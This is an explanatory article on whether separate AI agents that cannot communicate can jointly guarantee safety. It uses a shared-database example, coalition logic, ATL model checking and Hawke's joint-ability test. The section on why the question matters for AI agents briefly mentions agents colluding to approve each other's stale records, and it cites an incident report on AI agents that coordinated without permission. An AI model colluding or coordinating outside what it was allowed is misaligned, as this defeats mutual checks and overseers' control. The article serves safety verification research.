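# Guaranteeing safety across several AI agents that cannot observe each other

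## What it means for separate agents to guarantee safety together

A multi-agent system is a setting where two or more agents act and the actions of one affect the others. The agents may be people, firms, robots or AI systems. The AI systems of most interest today pair a large language model with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and repeat. In many multi-agent systems, actions that are harmless individually can do damage in combination. A group of agents can guarantee safety if its members can avoid every damaging combination for as long as the system runs. This is hardest to show when the agents belong to different owners and choose at the same moment, so that no agent sees what the others are choosing. Most of the tools for judging whether a group can guarantee safety come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other parties'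 decisions, and from a branch of logic that uses game-theoretic models.

### The two-database example

Two firms each keep a complete copy of a shared database, and an AI agent at each firm manages that firm's copy. Every night, each agent either updates its copy, which takes it offline until morning, or leaves it online. The agents choose at the same time, exchange no messages, and have no schedule for taking turns.

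The two copies must never be offline at the same time, because then nobody can reach the data. This is the safety property, a condition that must hold throughout a run. The firms also have a useful goal, which is to complete at least one update each night so that the data do not go stale.

| | Agent 2 updates | Agent 2 stays online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 updates | Unsafe: both copies offline | Safe, and one update done |
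| Agent 1 stays online | Safe, and one update done | Safe, but no update done |

"Update" and "stay online" are the agents' actions. One action from each agent makes a joint action, and each of the table's four cells gives the outcome of one joint action. The outcome also depends on the state, meaning how things stand when the agents act (here, both copies are up at nightfall). *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke, 2017) uses the standard formal model of this kind of situation, the concurrent game structure. This structure, which is enough to describe the database example completely, consists of a number of agents, a set of states, the number of actions open to each agent in each state, a function that gives the next state for each state and joint action, and a labelling that records which facts hold in which states.

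A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's action in every situation it may meet during the run. For example, "update on even-numbered nights" is a strategy. The coalition is the set of agents whose joint power is being assessed, and a joint plan gives each member one strategy. All other agents are outsiders, who may take any action available to them, including the most harmful one at the worst time.

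Whether a joint plan can guarantee safety depends on which agents are in the coalition. Suppose the company that hosts both copies has an agent that can take one copy down for repairs on any night. If that agent is outside the coalition, no joint plan of the two database agents can guarantee both conditions. If either agent updates, the host's agent may take down the only copy still running, and if neither does, no update gets done. If the host's agent joins the coalition, there is again a joint plan that guarantees both conditions.

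Without the host, each database agent can secure the safety property by staying online, or the useful goal by updating, whatever the other agent does. Neither agent can secure both conditions alone, because an agent that updates risks a double outage and an agent that stays online risks a night without an update.

The two agents satisfy both conditions on any night when exactly one of them updates. If agent 1 updates on even nights and agent 2 on odd nights, the schedule is safe and useful forever. The opposite schedule works equally well, and nothing in the situation favours either one, so separate agents have no way to settle on the same schedule. If each follows the schedule in which it updates tonight, both copies go down, even though each is doing its part in a good plan.

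Guaranteeing safety is hard because the agents also have a useful goal. If safety were the only goal, both agents could guarantee it by staying online every night. But people deploy agents to get something done, so a group that stays safe by doing nothing will soon be under pressure to act.

### A guarantee and a high success rate

A guarantee, in the strict sense, means success in every case that the assumptions allow. One failing case breaks it, however improbable. Hawke uses "ability" in this sense, which is close to what game theorists call having a winning strategy. Agents that might succeed by luck do not count as able to succeed.

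In the database example, if each agent updates independently with the same probability *p*, no value of *p* guarantees both that an update gets done and that the two copies are never offline together. Exactly one agent updates with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. It reaches that maximum at *p* = 0.5, where both copies go offline on a quarter of nights. Lowering *p* to 0.1 reduces double outages to 1% of nights, but then an update gets done on only 19% of nights.

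Suppose a cleverer method finds the right combination on 99.9% of nights. If each night's result is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure within a year is still about 31%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure would do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by Australia's industry department, says that an organisation may reasonably accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor. That probably covers a product catalogue that is out of date for one night, but not a hospital losing access to its records.

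A success rate also applies only to a particular set of partners, and it can collapse when the partners change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment with simulated drivers who had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. It paired a language model fine-tuned on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, with one fine-tuned on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, so these figures don't indicate how current systems would perform. The cause of the failure, conflicting rules, does not depend on the model, however. Each rule works when all drivers follow it, so testing each model only with others trained on the same rule would not have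 revealed the problem.

A guarantee has the opposite weakness. It covers every partner and every night that meets its assumptions, but nothing outside them. A proof that two agents can keep the database online gives little assurance if it assumes a shared clock and the firms' clocks differ by an hour.

### Three things an agent may fail to know

Hawke uses three versions of an old puzzle to separate three kinds of missing information. Two generals command armies in the hills above an enemy fortress. In the basic version, neither army can win alone, but a simultaneous attack is sure to succeed.

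In that version, the generals understand their situation completely and both want to win, but they cannot communicate and have not agreed on a time beforehand. Many joint plans would win, such as both attacking at dawn or both attacking at noon, but neither general can be sure that the other has picked the same one. Hawke calls this a game of almost perfect information, where the only thing each general doesn't know is the other's simultaneous choice. The two database agents are in the same position.

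In another version the generals can talk freely, but they will win only if they attack while the guard is changing, and neither knows when that happens. They don't know the current state, which game theorists call imperfect information. A database agent would have the same problem if it could not tell whether the other firm's copy had crashed during the afternoon.

In the remaining version, the generals can again talk, but one of them has false beliefs about the game itself. She thinks that her colleague's army is incompetent and would only get in the way, and that her own could win unaided. This is incomplete information, which means that a player is mistaken or uncertain about the structure of the game: who the players are, what they can do and what results from their actions. The database agents would have incomplete information if one of them wrongly believed that a third copy existed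 and that a double outage would therefore do no harm.

Hawke concludes that the generals cannot enforce victory in any of the three versions, and sees little difference between lacking the ability and having it without knowing how to use it. That seems right when judging a guarantee, since the data are equally unreachable either way. But the difference matters when repairing one, because information may be enough if a good joint plan exists and the agents cannot find it (a rota would be enough for the databases). If no good joint plan exists, as with the hostile host, somebody has to change what the agents are able to do.

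The obvious remedy for not knowing another agent's choice is to ask. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, Hawke calls a game tacit when the members of a coalition have no reliable communication, and vocal when they can communicate at will. In a vocal game with a shared goal, asking solves the problem. Agent 1 has no reason to lie when it announces that it will update, and agent 2 then has no reason to do anything except stay online. Reliable communication and a shared goal both matter. By a well-known impossibility result, unreliable messengers would not solve the generals' problem, and communication helps little without a shared goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, the players can promise to cooperate and then break the promise.

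### What the guarantee assumes

Hawke lists four assumptions about the members of a coalition. Each involves common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

- A shared goal, which Hawke calls solidarity. The members know who belongs to the coalition, and each acts as if the coalition's goals were its own.
- Minimal rationality. If a member has an action that guarantees its goals, it takes one, and it never willingly takes an action that guarantees their failure.
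- A known game. The members know which agents, states and actions there are, and exactly what each joint action leads to.
- A known state. At every point in the run the members know how things currently stand.

Saying that an AI agent "knows" a fact means only that the procedure that selects its action can use that fact.

The rationality condition is deliberately weak. It rules out an agent taking its copy offline when it knows the other copy is already down for an update, but it does not require an agent to weigh probabilities or guess well. On an ordinary night, the condition does not help the database agents choose, because both updating and staying online could turn out well or badly depending on what the other agent does. So the two agents can satisfy all four assumptions and still have no guarantee of safety. This makes the example a useful test of the claim that sensible, well-informed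 agents with a common purpose will work things out for themselves, since anyone who makes that claim has to explain how these two would do it.

Hawke leaves the four assumptions outside the formal model. They justify reading a given formula as a statement about ability, but the model includes no check that they hold for actual agents, so a guarantee about AI systems requires checking them separately. The most influential logics of coalitional ability rest on much the same four assumptions and, on Hawke's reading, also assume that the members of a coalition can communicate reliably.

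### Why the question arises for AI agents

Until recently, developers mostly tested AI systems one at a time. Hammond and colleagues, in their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that this misses failures that come from interaction between systems. They sort those failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. For example, both database agents want both conditions met, but both update. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives partly differ. Suppose each firm wants its own copy to be the fresh one. Each agent then has a reason to update and let the other wait, which may lead to a double outage that neither firm wants. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. If each agent also had to inspect the other's copy, the two might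 start approving each other's stale records.

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' own objectives. Their claim about communication is convincing, at least where the agents have time to talk and a working channel, but their claim about reasoning is less convincing. However intelligent agent 1 is, it cannot work out that tonight is its turn if nothing in the world makes it so. Two copies of the same model that reason identically from identical information would choose the same action when they need to choose different ones. Hammond and colleagues note that miscoordination is likely to persist in split-second decisions and where communication takes too many resources or privacy forbids it.

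Making each agent faithful to its owner does not guarantee safety either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge, and *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a conference paper, starts from the premise that failures of cooperation could be catastrophic even among aligned agents. The same paper warns that toy experiments with current language models are poor evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. That caution applies to any measurement made on something as small as the database game, but the game still shows what four reasonable assumptions fail to imply, and that result holds however real agents behave.

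By 2026, official guidance included the observation that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even when each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written after several cases in which AI agents coordinated without permission, makes the broader claim that many safety-relevant properties of individual agents do not carry over to the group.

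Reid and colleagues deal most directly with agents that belong to different organisations. They distinguish three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance one organisation controls every agent, so if one firm ran both database agents it could assign their roles. Under federated governance several organisations accept a common framework, so the two firms could write a rota into their contract. In open environments no authority covers everyone, and any rule has to come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. By default, neither firm can inspect how the other's agent works or what it is currently doing, and each firm's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Messages are of limited help, because the same word can mean different things to different firms. Reid and colleagues give the example of a data field labelled "deadline", and the message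 "updating tonight" could be misunderstood in the same way between firms in different time zones.

How common this is remains uncertain. Reid and colleagues report, from conversations with a selection of companies, that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. But agents inside organisations already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, without anyone having planned it. Two firms' agents maintaining the same database would interact in much the same way, and neither firm could properly test the agents together without the other's cooperation.

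## Checking that a safe joint plan exists

Separate agents can find a safe joint plan only if one exists, so it makes sense to check for one first. The check needs a model of the environment the agents share, covering what each party can do in each situation and what each combination of actions leads to. It doesn't need information about how the agents make decisions. Two firms that refuse to let each other inspect their agents could still run the check together if they agree on the model.

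### A model of who can do what

For example, two agents might serve a queue that has room for three jobs. Every hour, customers add zero, one or two jobs, and each agent clears one job or none. Everyone acts at the same time, and an agent can clear a job in the hour it arrives. If the queue starts an hour with *q* jobs, customers add *a* and the agents clear *c* in total, the queue ends the hour with *q* + *a* − *c* jobs, or zero if that number is negative. The safety property is that the queue never ends an hour with more than three jobs.

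Written out in full as a concurrent game structure, the queue has six components:

- A number *k* of players. Here *k* = 3: the two agents and the customers, whom the model can treat as one player because they are all outsiders.
- A finite set *Q* of states. These are the queue lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, plus one state for an overflow, which leads only back to itself.
- A finite set Π of propositions, meaning the facts of interest. The queue needs only one, "safe".
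- A labelling π, which gives the propositions that are true in each state. "Safe" is true everywhere except in the overflow state.
- A number *d*ₐ(*q*) of actions open to player *a* in state *q*, which is at least one. Each agent has two actions and the customers have three.
- A transition function δ, which gives the next state for each state and joint action.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), measure the size of such a structure by its number of transitions, which is the total number of joint actions across all states. Each state of the queue has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint actions, so its five states have 60 transitions.

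People can easily make mistakes about what each player can see when it acts. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable *x* while its environment sets a variable *y*. If the environment must choose *y* without seeing the new *x*, it has two actions (true and false) and cannot ensure that the variables stay equal. If it can react to *x* within the same step, it has two more actions, "copy *x*" and "do the opposite of *x*", and can keep the variables equal forever. Both games allow the same sequences of states, so nobody could tell them apart from a list of possible runs.

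In the database example, the same mistake would make the check certify a guarantee that the real agents don't have. If the model wrongly lets agent 2 react to agent 1's choice, agent 2 can do the opposite every night and ensure both safety and a nightly update on its own.

### What it means for a coalition to be able to do something

Marc Pauly's coalition logic (2001) describes what groups can bring about in a single step. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, is true in a state if the members of coalition A can each choose an action so that φ is true in the next state whatever the agents outside A do. When the queue holds three jobs, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩safe is true because two clearances cancel out the largest possible arrival, but ⟨⟨1⟩⟩safe is false because agent 2 may clear nothing.

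The definition fixes the coalition's actions and then considers every response, as if the outsiders had seen those actions in advance. So even when the coalition cannot guarantee safety, the outsiders may be unable to cause a failure on purpose. For example, agent 1 cannot guarantee that exactly one database update happens tonight, but agent 2 cannot guarantee that it won't, because each would need to know what the other is about to do. Assuming the worst about outsiders still seems right for a safety guarantee, which should not depend on their failing to guess the coalition's actions.

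Alur and colleagues introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which extends this idea from single steps to whole runs. A strategy in ATL gives an action for every possible history of states. The symbol ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ goes in front of a claim that φ holds next, always holds, or holds until ψ does. Coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only "next".

The main formula for safety is "⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always safe". It is true in state *q* if there is a set of strategies, one for each member of A, such that every run that starts in *q* and follows those strategies contains only safe states. So *q* itself must be safe.

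⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means only that some good run is possible if the coalition A contains every player, and that every run is good if A is empty. Older temporal logics can express only these two extremes, which can lead people to verify less than they intended. Alur and colleagues give the example of the memory protocol of the Gigamax multiprocessor, which was required never to block a processor permanently from a memory cell. The formula the verifiers used established only that a processor could get access if all the processors cooperated. The ATL version requires that it can get access whatever the others do.

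Checking each agent separately can show that none can break the safety property on its own. Alur and colleagues point out that this is necessary for every run of the combined system to be safe, but not sufficient. Both database agents meet this condition, since neither can cause a double outage while the other stays online, but the outage still happens if they both update.

Checking safety and usefulness separately is another shortcut that fails. A single database agent would pass both checks because it can achieve either goal alone, but it cannot achieve both together. The solution is to have each state record what happened the night before, so that "a copy stayed online and an update got done" becomes a single fact about the state, and then to check that this fact always holds. Some goals combine claims about time in ways that ATL cannot express, such as "whenever a process is waiting,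 it eventually gets a turn". These need an extension called ATL\*, for which checking takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### The algorithm

The definition of "⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always safe" involves infinitely many strategies and infinitely long runs, but a short procedure is enough to decide it:

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. Delete every state from which the coalition cannot force the next state to be in the current set.
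3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

Alur and colleagues write Pre(A, ρ) for the set of states from which coalition A can force the next state into the set ρ. Each pass replaces ρ with the safe states in Pre(A, ρ). The procedure must stop because there are finitely many states and every pass except the last removes at least one. The final set, called a greatest fixed point, is the largest set of safe states in which the coalition can keep the run indefinitely.

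In every state that survives, the coalition has a joint action that leads to another surviving state whatever the outsiders do, so it can stay safe forever. If pass *n* deletes a state, no joint plan can guarantee safety for *n* more steps from that state. The procedure also produces a plan, as a table that lists one joint action for each surviving state. The members can follow it without remembering the past, as long as they can see the current state.

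For the queue, the results depend on whether the coalition contains one agent or both:

| | States left, agent 1 alone | States left, both agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| After pass 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 (stop) |
| After pass 2 | 0, 1 | |
| After pass 3 | 0 | |
| After pass 4 | none | |

Agent 1 alone can clear one job an hour. In the worst case, customers add two jobs and agent 2 clears none, so the queue grows by one each hour. The first pass deletes state 3 because the next state may be an overflow. It keeps state 2, which leads at worst to state 3, itself a safe state. The second pass deletes state 2 because state 3 is no longer in the set, and the next two passes delete states 1 and 0 for the same reason. Agent 1 can therefore guarantee three safe hours from an empty queue, but not four.

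The two agents together keep all four states. When the queue holds three jobs, each agent must clear one. At two jobs, only one agent has to clear a job, because the queue then grows to three at most. At zero or one, neither has to do anything.

Only some assumptions about the outsiders would let agent 1 keep the queue safe. Suppose that the customers will always, sooner or later, have another hour in which they add nothing. Alur and colleagues call assumptions of this kind fairness constraints, and show how they can help with goals that only need to be met eventually. In their model of a railway crossing, a train cannot guarantee that it will get through, because the controller might refuse it forever. The train can guarantee it if the controller must grant infinitely many requests whenever it receives infinitely many. But fairness doesn't help agent 1 keep the queue safe, because the customers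 can cause an overflow within four hours and have their quiet hour afterwards. If customers could add at most one job an hour from the start, agent 1 could keep the queue safe whichever of the four states it started in.

Alur and colleagues show that when the agents fully observe the state, the check takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. This can still be a long time, because the number of transitions grows quickly. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state, and a system with twenty yes-or-no variables can have more than a million states. With hidden state, the problem is undecidable in general.

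### Two laws of coalitional ability

Some questions about a coalition can be settled without running the algorithm, by reasoning from what smaller groups can do. The main law here is superadditivity. If two coalitions have no members in common, and A can secure φ while B can secure ψ, then A and B together can secure both:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ together imply ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩(φ and ψ), if A and B are disjoint.

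The law holds because A's actions secure φ no matter what the other agents do, including those in B. B's actions secure ψ in the same way, so both goals are met if both coalitions take these actions. The law also holds for whole runs if φ and ψ are properties that must always hold. In the database example, agent 1 can secure safety by staying online and agent 2 can secure an update by updating, so together they can secure both conditions.

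The coalitions must be disjoint because an agent cannot take two different actions at once. The law gives only a lower bound on what a group can do. For example, the two queue agents can keep the queue safe forever together, but the law does not imply this because neither can keep it safe alone for more than a few hours.

Superadditivity also gives a quick way to refute a claim that the coalition has a plan certain to prevent an overflow. It is enough to find one plan with which the outsiders are certain to cause an overflow. If both plans existed, the two groups could follow them at the same time, and the overflow would have to both happen and not happen.

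The other law is monotonicity. If a coalition can secure φ, and φ implies ψ, then it can also secure ψ. For example, the two queue agents can keep the queue at two jobs or fewer if it starts there, so they can also keep it at three or fewer. Engineers can therefore prove a stricter property, with some margin built in, and then rely on the looser one. Adding agents to a coalition also never weakens it, because the new members can still do whatever they would have done outside it.

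Both laws hold for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, but Hawke shows that they fail for coalitions whose members cannot communicate. The database example helps show why. Superadditivity also applies there with the roles reversed, which gives a second good joint plan, so the agents may follow parts of different plans.

### What a positive answer leaves out

Alur and colleagues explain ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ as a game between a protagonist, who picks the actions of every coalition member, and an antagonist, who picks the actions of everyone else. A positive answer means that a single protagonist could win, but not necessarily that several members, each picking only its own action, would choose compatible actions.

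This problem doesn't arise in the queue example, because both agents can clear a job every hour. But suppose the operators also require at least one agent to be free for other work whenever the queue holds two jobs. A safe joint plan still exists, in which exactly one agent clears a job at that point, but nothing determines which one. If each agent leaves the job to the other and the customers add two more, the queue overflows. The algorithm gives a positive answer with or without the new requirement.

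One response is that this modelling assumption is harmless. A single designer who controls every component can take the table of joint actions that the algorithm produces and install each component's part. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, takes the same view of software agents. Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, computes ATL strategies in advance and turns them into plans for an agent to follow. Léveillé assumes that coalition members cooperate, and treats their need to agree on a goal as a minor limitation because in practice they could simply communicate.

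However, the game that Léveillé uses to demonstrate the tool suggests that agreeing on a goal may not be enough. Two agents have to reach a treasure and mine it at the same moment, and each may mine only once. Léveillé notes that two agents already at the treasure could mine immediately, or could first try to move right (which leaves them in place) and then mine. If one mines immediately and the other tries to move first, both waste their only attempt, even though each is following its part of a winning plan for the same goal. Léveillé reports that the agents succeed from the one starting position demonstrated, but that doesn't rule out a mismatch from other positions.

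Hawke takes the opposing view that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ hides an assumption of communication. On this view, the formula describes a real ability only if each member knows what the other members intend to do. The formula is then very demanding in treating outsiders as adversaries, but very generous in assuming that members know each other's intentions.

The two readings agree about which formulas are true, so the choice between them matters only when someone relies on the result. I think the harmless reading is right when one owner controls all the agents and can install the plan, and Hawke's is right when the agents have different owners. With different owners, a positive answer shows only what the agents could do if they had some way of settling on a plan, and someone still has to show that they have one. A negative answer needs no such caveat, because there is no plan for the agents to settle on, even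 by communicating.

### What current tools can check

Several research groups have built software that runs these checks. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool for the more expressive ATL\*. For runs of limited length, the tool combines the system with a small automaton that tracks progress towards the goal, then uses the same procedure of repeated deletion. The tool is symbolic, meaning it represents sets of states with compact logical expressions and can process many states at once, whereas an explicit tool lists them individually.

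*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies a checker called STV to a suborbital rocket. The rocket is the only member of its coalition and can either keep its engine running or shut it down. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) looks for joint plans simple enough to write as short lists of if-then rules. A language model generates candidate plans, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects them.

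| Work | What the tool checked | Size of model | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli | Counter benchmark, limited runs, explicit | Nearly 500,000 states | Over 27 hours |
| Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli | Counter benchmark, limited runs, symbolic | Over 3 million states | Under 1.5 hours |
| Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli | Fair turns for six processes, infinite runs | 257 states | 21 seconds (an earlier tool took about 17 hours) |
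| Kurpiewski and colleagues | Rocket stays near its planned path whenever its engine is off | 11,210 states | 0.08 seconds |
| Kurpiewski and colleagues | The same property with a minimum probability | 11,210 states | 33 to 61 minutes |
| Aruta and colleagues | Short rule-based plans for 11 agents | 50 states | About 200 seconds |
| Léveillé | Plans for one agent in the treasure game | Grid of 12 cells | Just under 5 minutes |

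These times come from different machines and different problems, so they give only a rough idea of what is feasible. Still, the plain "always safe" check seems fast when the state is fully observed. Most of the computing time comes from asking for more, such as probabilities, complex goals over infinite runs, or plans short enough to write down.

Three million states correspond to about 21 or 22 yes-or-no variables. That is enough to describe a small shared resource, but far too few to describe the inside of a language model. The check doesn't require that, because it considers every action an outsider could take and prescribes the members' actions. Listing all the possible actions is probably the harder task. A language-model agent that can run arbitrary commands may have options that nobody thought to include, and a positive answer doesn't cover those.

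Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also try their tool on a problem closer to group safety. Two automated defenders protect five servers against one attacker, and their actions draw on a shared budget. The check finds the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that a particular server is uncompromised at the end of a ten-step run. It is between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule that determines which defensive actions the observed evidence permits. This is a good use of the method, since a designer can learn from it how much capacity the group needs. But the server could still be compromised earlier in the run, and the guarantee assumes that the defenders follow one joint plan. If each defender drew on the budget without knowing the other's choice, both might use units to restore the same server, so they could need a larger budget.

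The experiment by Aruta and colleagues shows how much harder the problem becomes when the plan must be simple. An existing tool that searches through all the rule lists took about 312 seconds on a model with 12 states and timed out at 14. Using a language model to suggest candidates made larger cases feasible, and the overall procedure classified 92% of 1,411 test cases correctly. Every plan it accepts has passed the formal check, so its errors don't produce false guarantees, but failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. An ordinary ATL check can sometimes prove this, because if no plan of any kind exists, no simple plan exists either.

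The rocket results depend heavily on the model. Without probabilities, the check finds that the rocket can always stay near its planned path whenever its engine is off, but with probabilities, and at the finest time resolution, it cannot do this with a probability of even one half. A plan that worked in all weather would succeed with probability 1, so the simpler model probably assumes that favourable weather can be chosen, whereas a guarantee would have to hold in the worst weather. The answer for a probability of one half also changes with the model's time step. It is positive at 1 second, negative at 0.5, positive at 0.2 and negative at 0.1.

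## Checking that each agent can find its part alone

Even when a safe joint plan exists, agents with different owners need a way to settle on it. Hawke's Strategic Coordination Logic, a variant of coalition logic, includes a test of whether two agents can do this by reasoning, without exchanging messages. The logic keeps ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ for what the members of A can secure if they communicate, and adds ((A))φ for what they can secure even if they cannot. Like coalition logic, it deals with one simultaneous move at a time.

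### The test

For two agents with a shared goal, the test has three steps:

1. Check that at least one joint action achieves the goal.
2. For each agent, discard every action that defeats the goal whatever the partner does.
3. Check whether either agent has an action that achieves the goal with every action the partner has left.

The agents have joint ability if both checks succeed. Let R₁ be the set of agent 1's actions that achieve φ together with at least one action of agent 2, and let R₂ be the corresponding set for agent 2. Then ((1, 2))φ is true if neither set is empty and at least one of them contains an action that achieves φ with every action in the other.

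The assumptions about coalition members justify requiring only one agent to have a sure action. Each agent knows that its partner shares its goal and is minimally rational, so it can count on the partner not to sabotage that goal. If an agent then has a sure action, it will take it, and the partner's choice among its own remaining actions no longer matters.

Step 1 prevents a false positive when the goal is impossible. In that case, both agents would discard all their actions, and any action would count as succeeding against all remaining actions because there would be none.

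With two agents, one round of discarding is enough. An action survives only if it succeeds together with some action of the partner, and the partner's action then survives for the same reason, so a second round would discard nothing.

### Three small games

Hawke tries the test on small games in which each agent chooses between action 0 and action 1. Three of them have a single goal:

| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Two matching solutions | One losing combination | One winning combination |
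| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 0, 1 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 1, 0 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 1, 1 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Actions discarded | None | None | Action 1, by both |
| Sure action | None | Action 0, for both | Action 0, for both |
| Joint ability? | No | Yes | Yes |

If the two generals can attack at dawn or at noon, they are playing the game with two matching solutions. Either time could work, so neither general can rule one out, but neither time is sure to work. Jin, Liu and Xiong, in *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities of Structured Strategies with Bounded Complexity* (2025), trace this kind of failure to incomparable choices. Two choices are incomparable if each succeeds in some case where the other fails, as dawn and noon do. They prove that if a joint plan survives the agents' reasoning but the agents still lack joint ability, some agent has two incomparable choices left.

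The database agents would be playing the game with one losing combination if safety were their only goal, with staying online as action 0.

An example of the game with one winning combination is a payment that goes through only if two agents both approve it. Approving is not a sure action at first, because the partner might refuse. But refusing is hopeless for either agent, so each can rely on the other to approve. Hawke points out that the agents would also succeed if they could talk, but for a different reason, since they would agree to approve.

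Both of these games pass the test, but the guarantee is more robust in the database game, where an agent that stays online keeps the data reachable even if its partner malfunctions. In the payment game, approving the payment achieves nothing if the other agent refuses by mistake. Anyone relying on a positive result should therefore check whether some agent had a sure action before the discarding or only after it.

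Liu, Xiong and colleagues summarise the test differently in *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities under Strategy Commitments* (2020): the agents have joint ability only if every combination of remaining actions achieves the goal. If this is read literally, the game with one losing combination would fail the test, because 1, 1 still remains. The game passes under Hawke's definition because an agent with a sure action takes that action.

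### The same test in terms of knowledge

Hawke also formulates the test using public announcement logic, which describes how a group's knowledge changes when all its members learn the same fact. He treats each joint action as a possible situation. An agent chooses its own action but not its partner's, so it cannot tell apart joint actions in which its own action is the same. Agent *a* knows that φ will result, written K*ₐ*φ, if every joint action containing its chosen action leads to φ. It considers φ possible, written K̂*ₐ*φ, if at least one of them does.

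The agents then have joint ability if this formula is true of some joint action:

⟨K̂₁φ ∧ K̂₂φ⟩(K₁φ ∨ K₂φ)

The part in angle brackets is the announcement. It deletes every joint action in which some agent knows that the goal will fail. The rest is true if, after the deletion, at least one agent knows that the goal will succeed. The members each draw the same inference from their common knowledge, without anyone announcing anything.

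In the payment example, before the announcement, an agent that approves considers two joint actions possible, one where its partner also approves and one where its partner refuses. The announcement rules out the refusal, so the agent knows that the payment will go through. In the game with two matching solutions, the announcement rules out nothing, so a general who attacks at dawn still doesn't know whether the other will.

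Hawke proves that the two formulations always agree. The version with knowledge also shows exactly what communication adds. He defines ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ by the members' distributed knowledge, which is what they would know if they pooled their information. Two agents that pool what they know about their own choices know the whole joint action, so they need only one joint action that works.

### Abilities that no longer add up

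The database agents have two goals, and the verdict depends on which goal, or which combination of goals, the test covers:

| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Safe | Update done | Safe and update done | Agent 1 updates and agent 2 stays online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update, update | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Update, stay online | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Stay online, update | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Stay online, stay online | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
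| Joint ability? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Safety and a completed update each pass the check separately, because either agent can secure either goal alone. The combined goal fails because it has two solutions, and the agents miss the goal if each follows a different one, as in the generals' problem. Hawke uses a game of the same form to show that superadditivity fails without communication. Even if agent 1 can secure φ and agent 2 can secure ψ, this does not guarantee that they can jointly secure both.

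This matters when different organisations certify their own agents. Suppose firm 1 proves that its agent can always keep the data reachable, and firm 2 proves that its agent can always get an update done. Together, the proofs show that a good joint plan exists, but both agents may still do the update on the same night. The proofs would be enough if each firm also committed its agent to the action used in its proof and knew of the other's commitment.

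### Strict goals that are easier than loose ones

Monotonicity also fails, because agents may be able to secure a strict goal but not a looser goal that it implies. Suppose that two agents write parts of a shared file, and each can use format 1 or format 2. If the goal is "both use format 1", format 2 fails whatever the partner does, so each agent discards it and they succeed. If the goal is "both use the same format", either format works if the partner uses it too, so neither agent can discard one, and neither format is sure to work.

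This may seem paradoxical, since two agents that both use format 1 are using the same format. It happens because the outcome must satisfy the goal in ((A))φ, and the agents also reason from that goal when they discard actions. A looser goal is easier to satisfy, but it gives the agents fewer grounds for ruling actions out.

An agent with the loose goal could adopt the strict one on its own initiative, but it could equally well adopt "both use format 2". Better reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues give the same pair of success tables as a counterexample for their notion of joint ability, which assumes that agents can repeatedly eliminate dominated choices.

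The main lesson for people who write specifications is to test the exact goal that the agents will receive. Engineers can prove a strict property and rely on a looser one, but only if they give both agents the strict property as their goal and each agent knows that the other has it. If they prove the strict property but give the agents the looser one, perhaps to leave them flexibility, they lose the guarantee. A looser goal gives a single agent more ways to succeed, but agents that cannot communicate may choose ways that are incompatible with each other.

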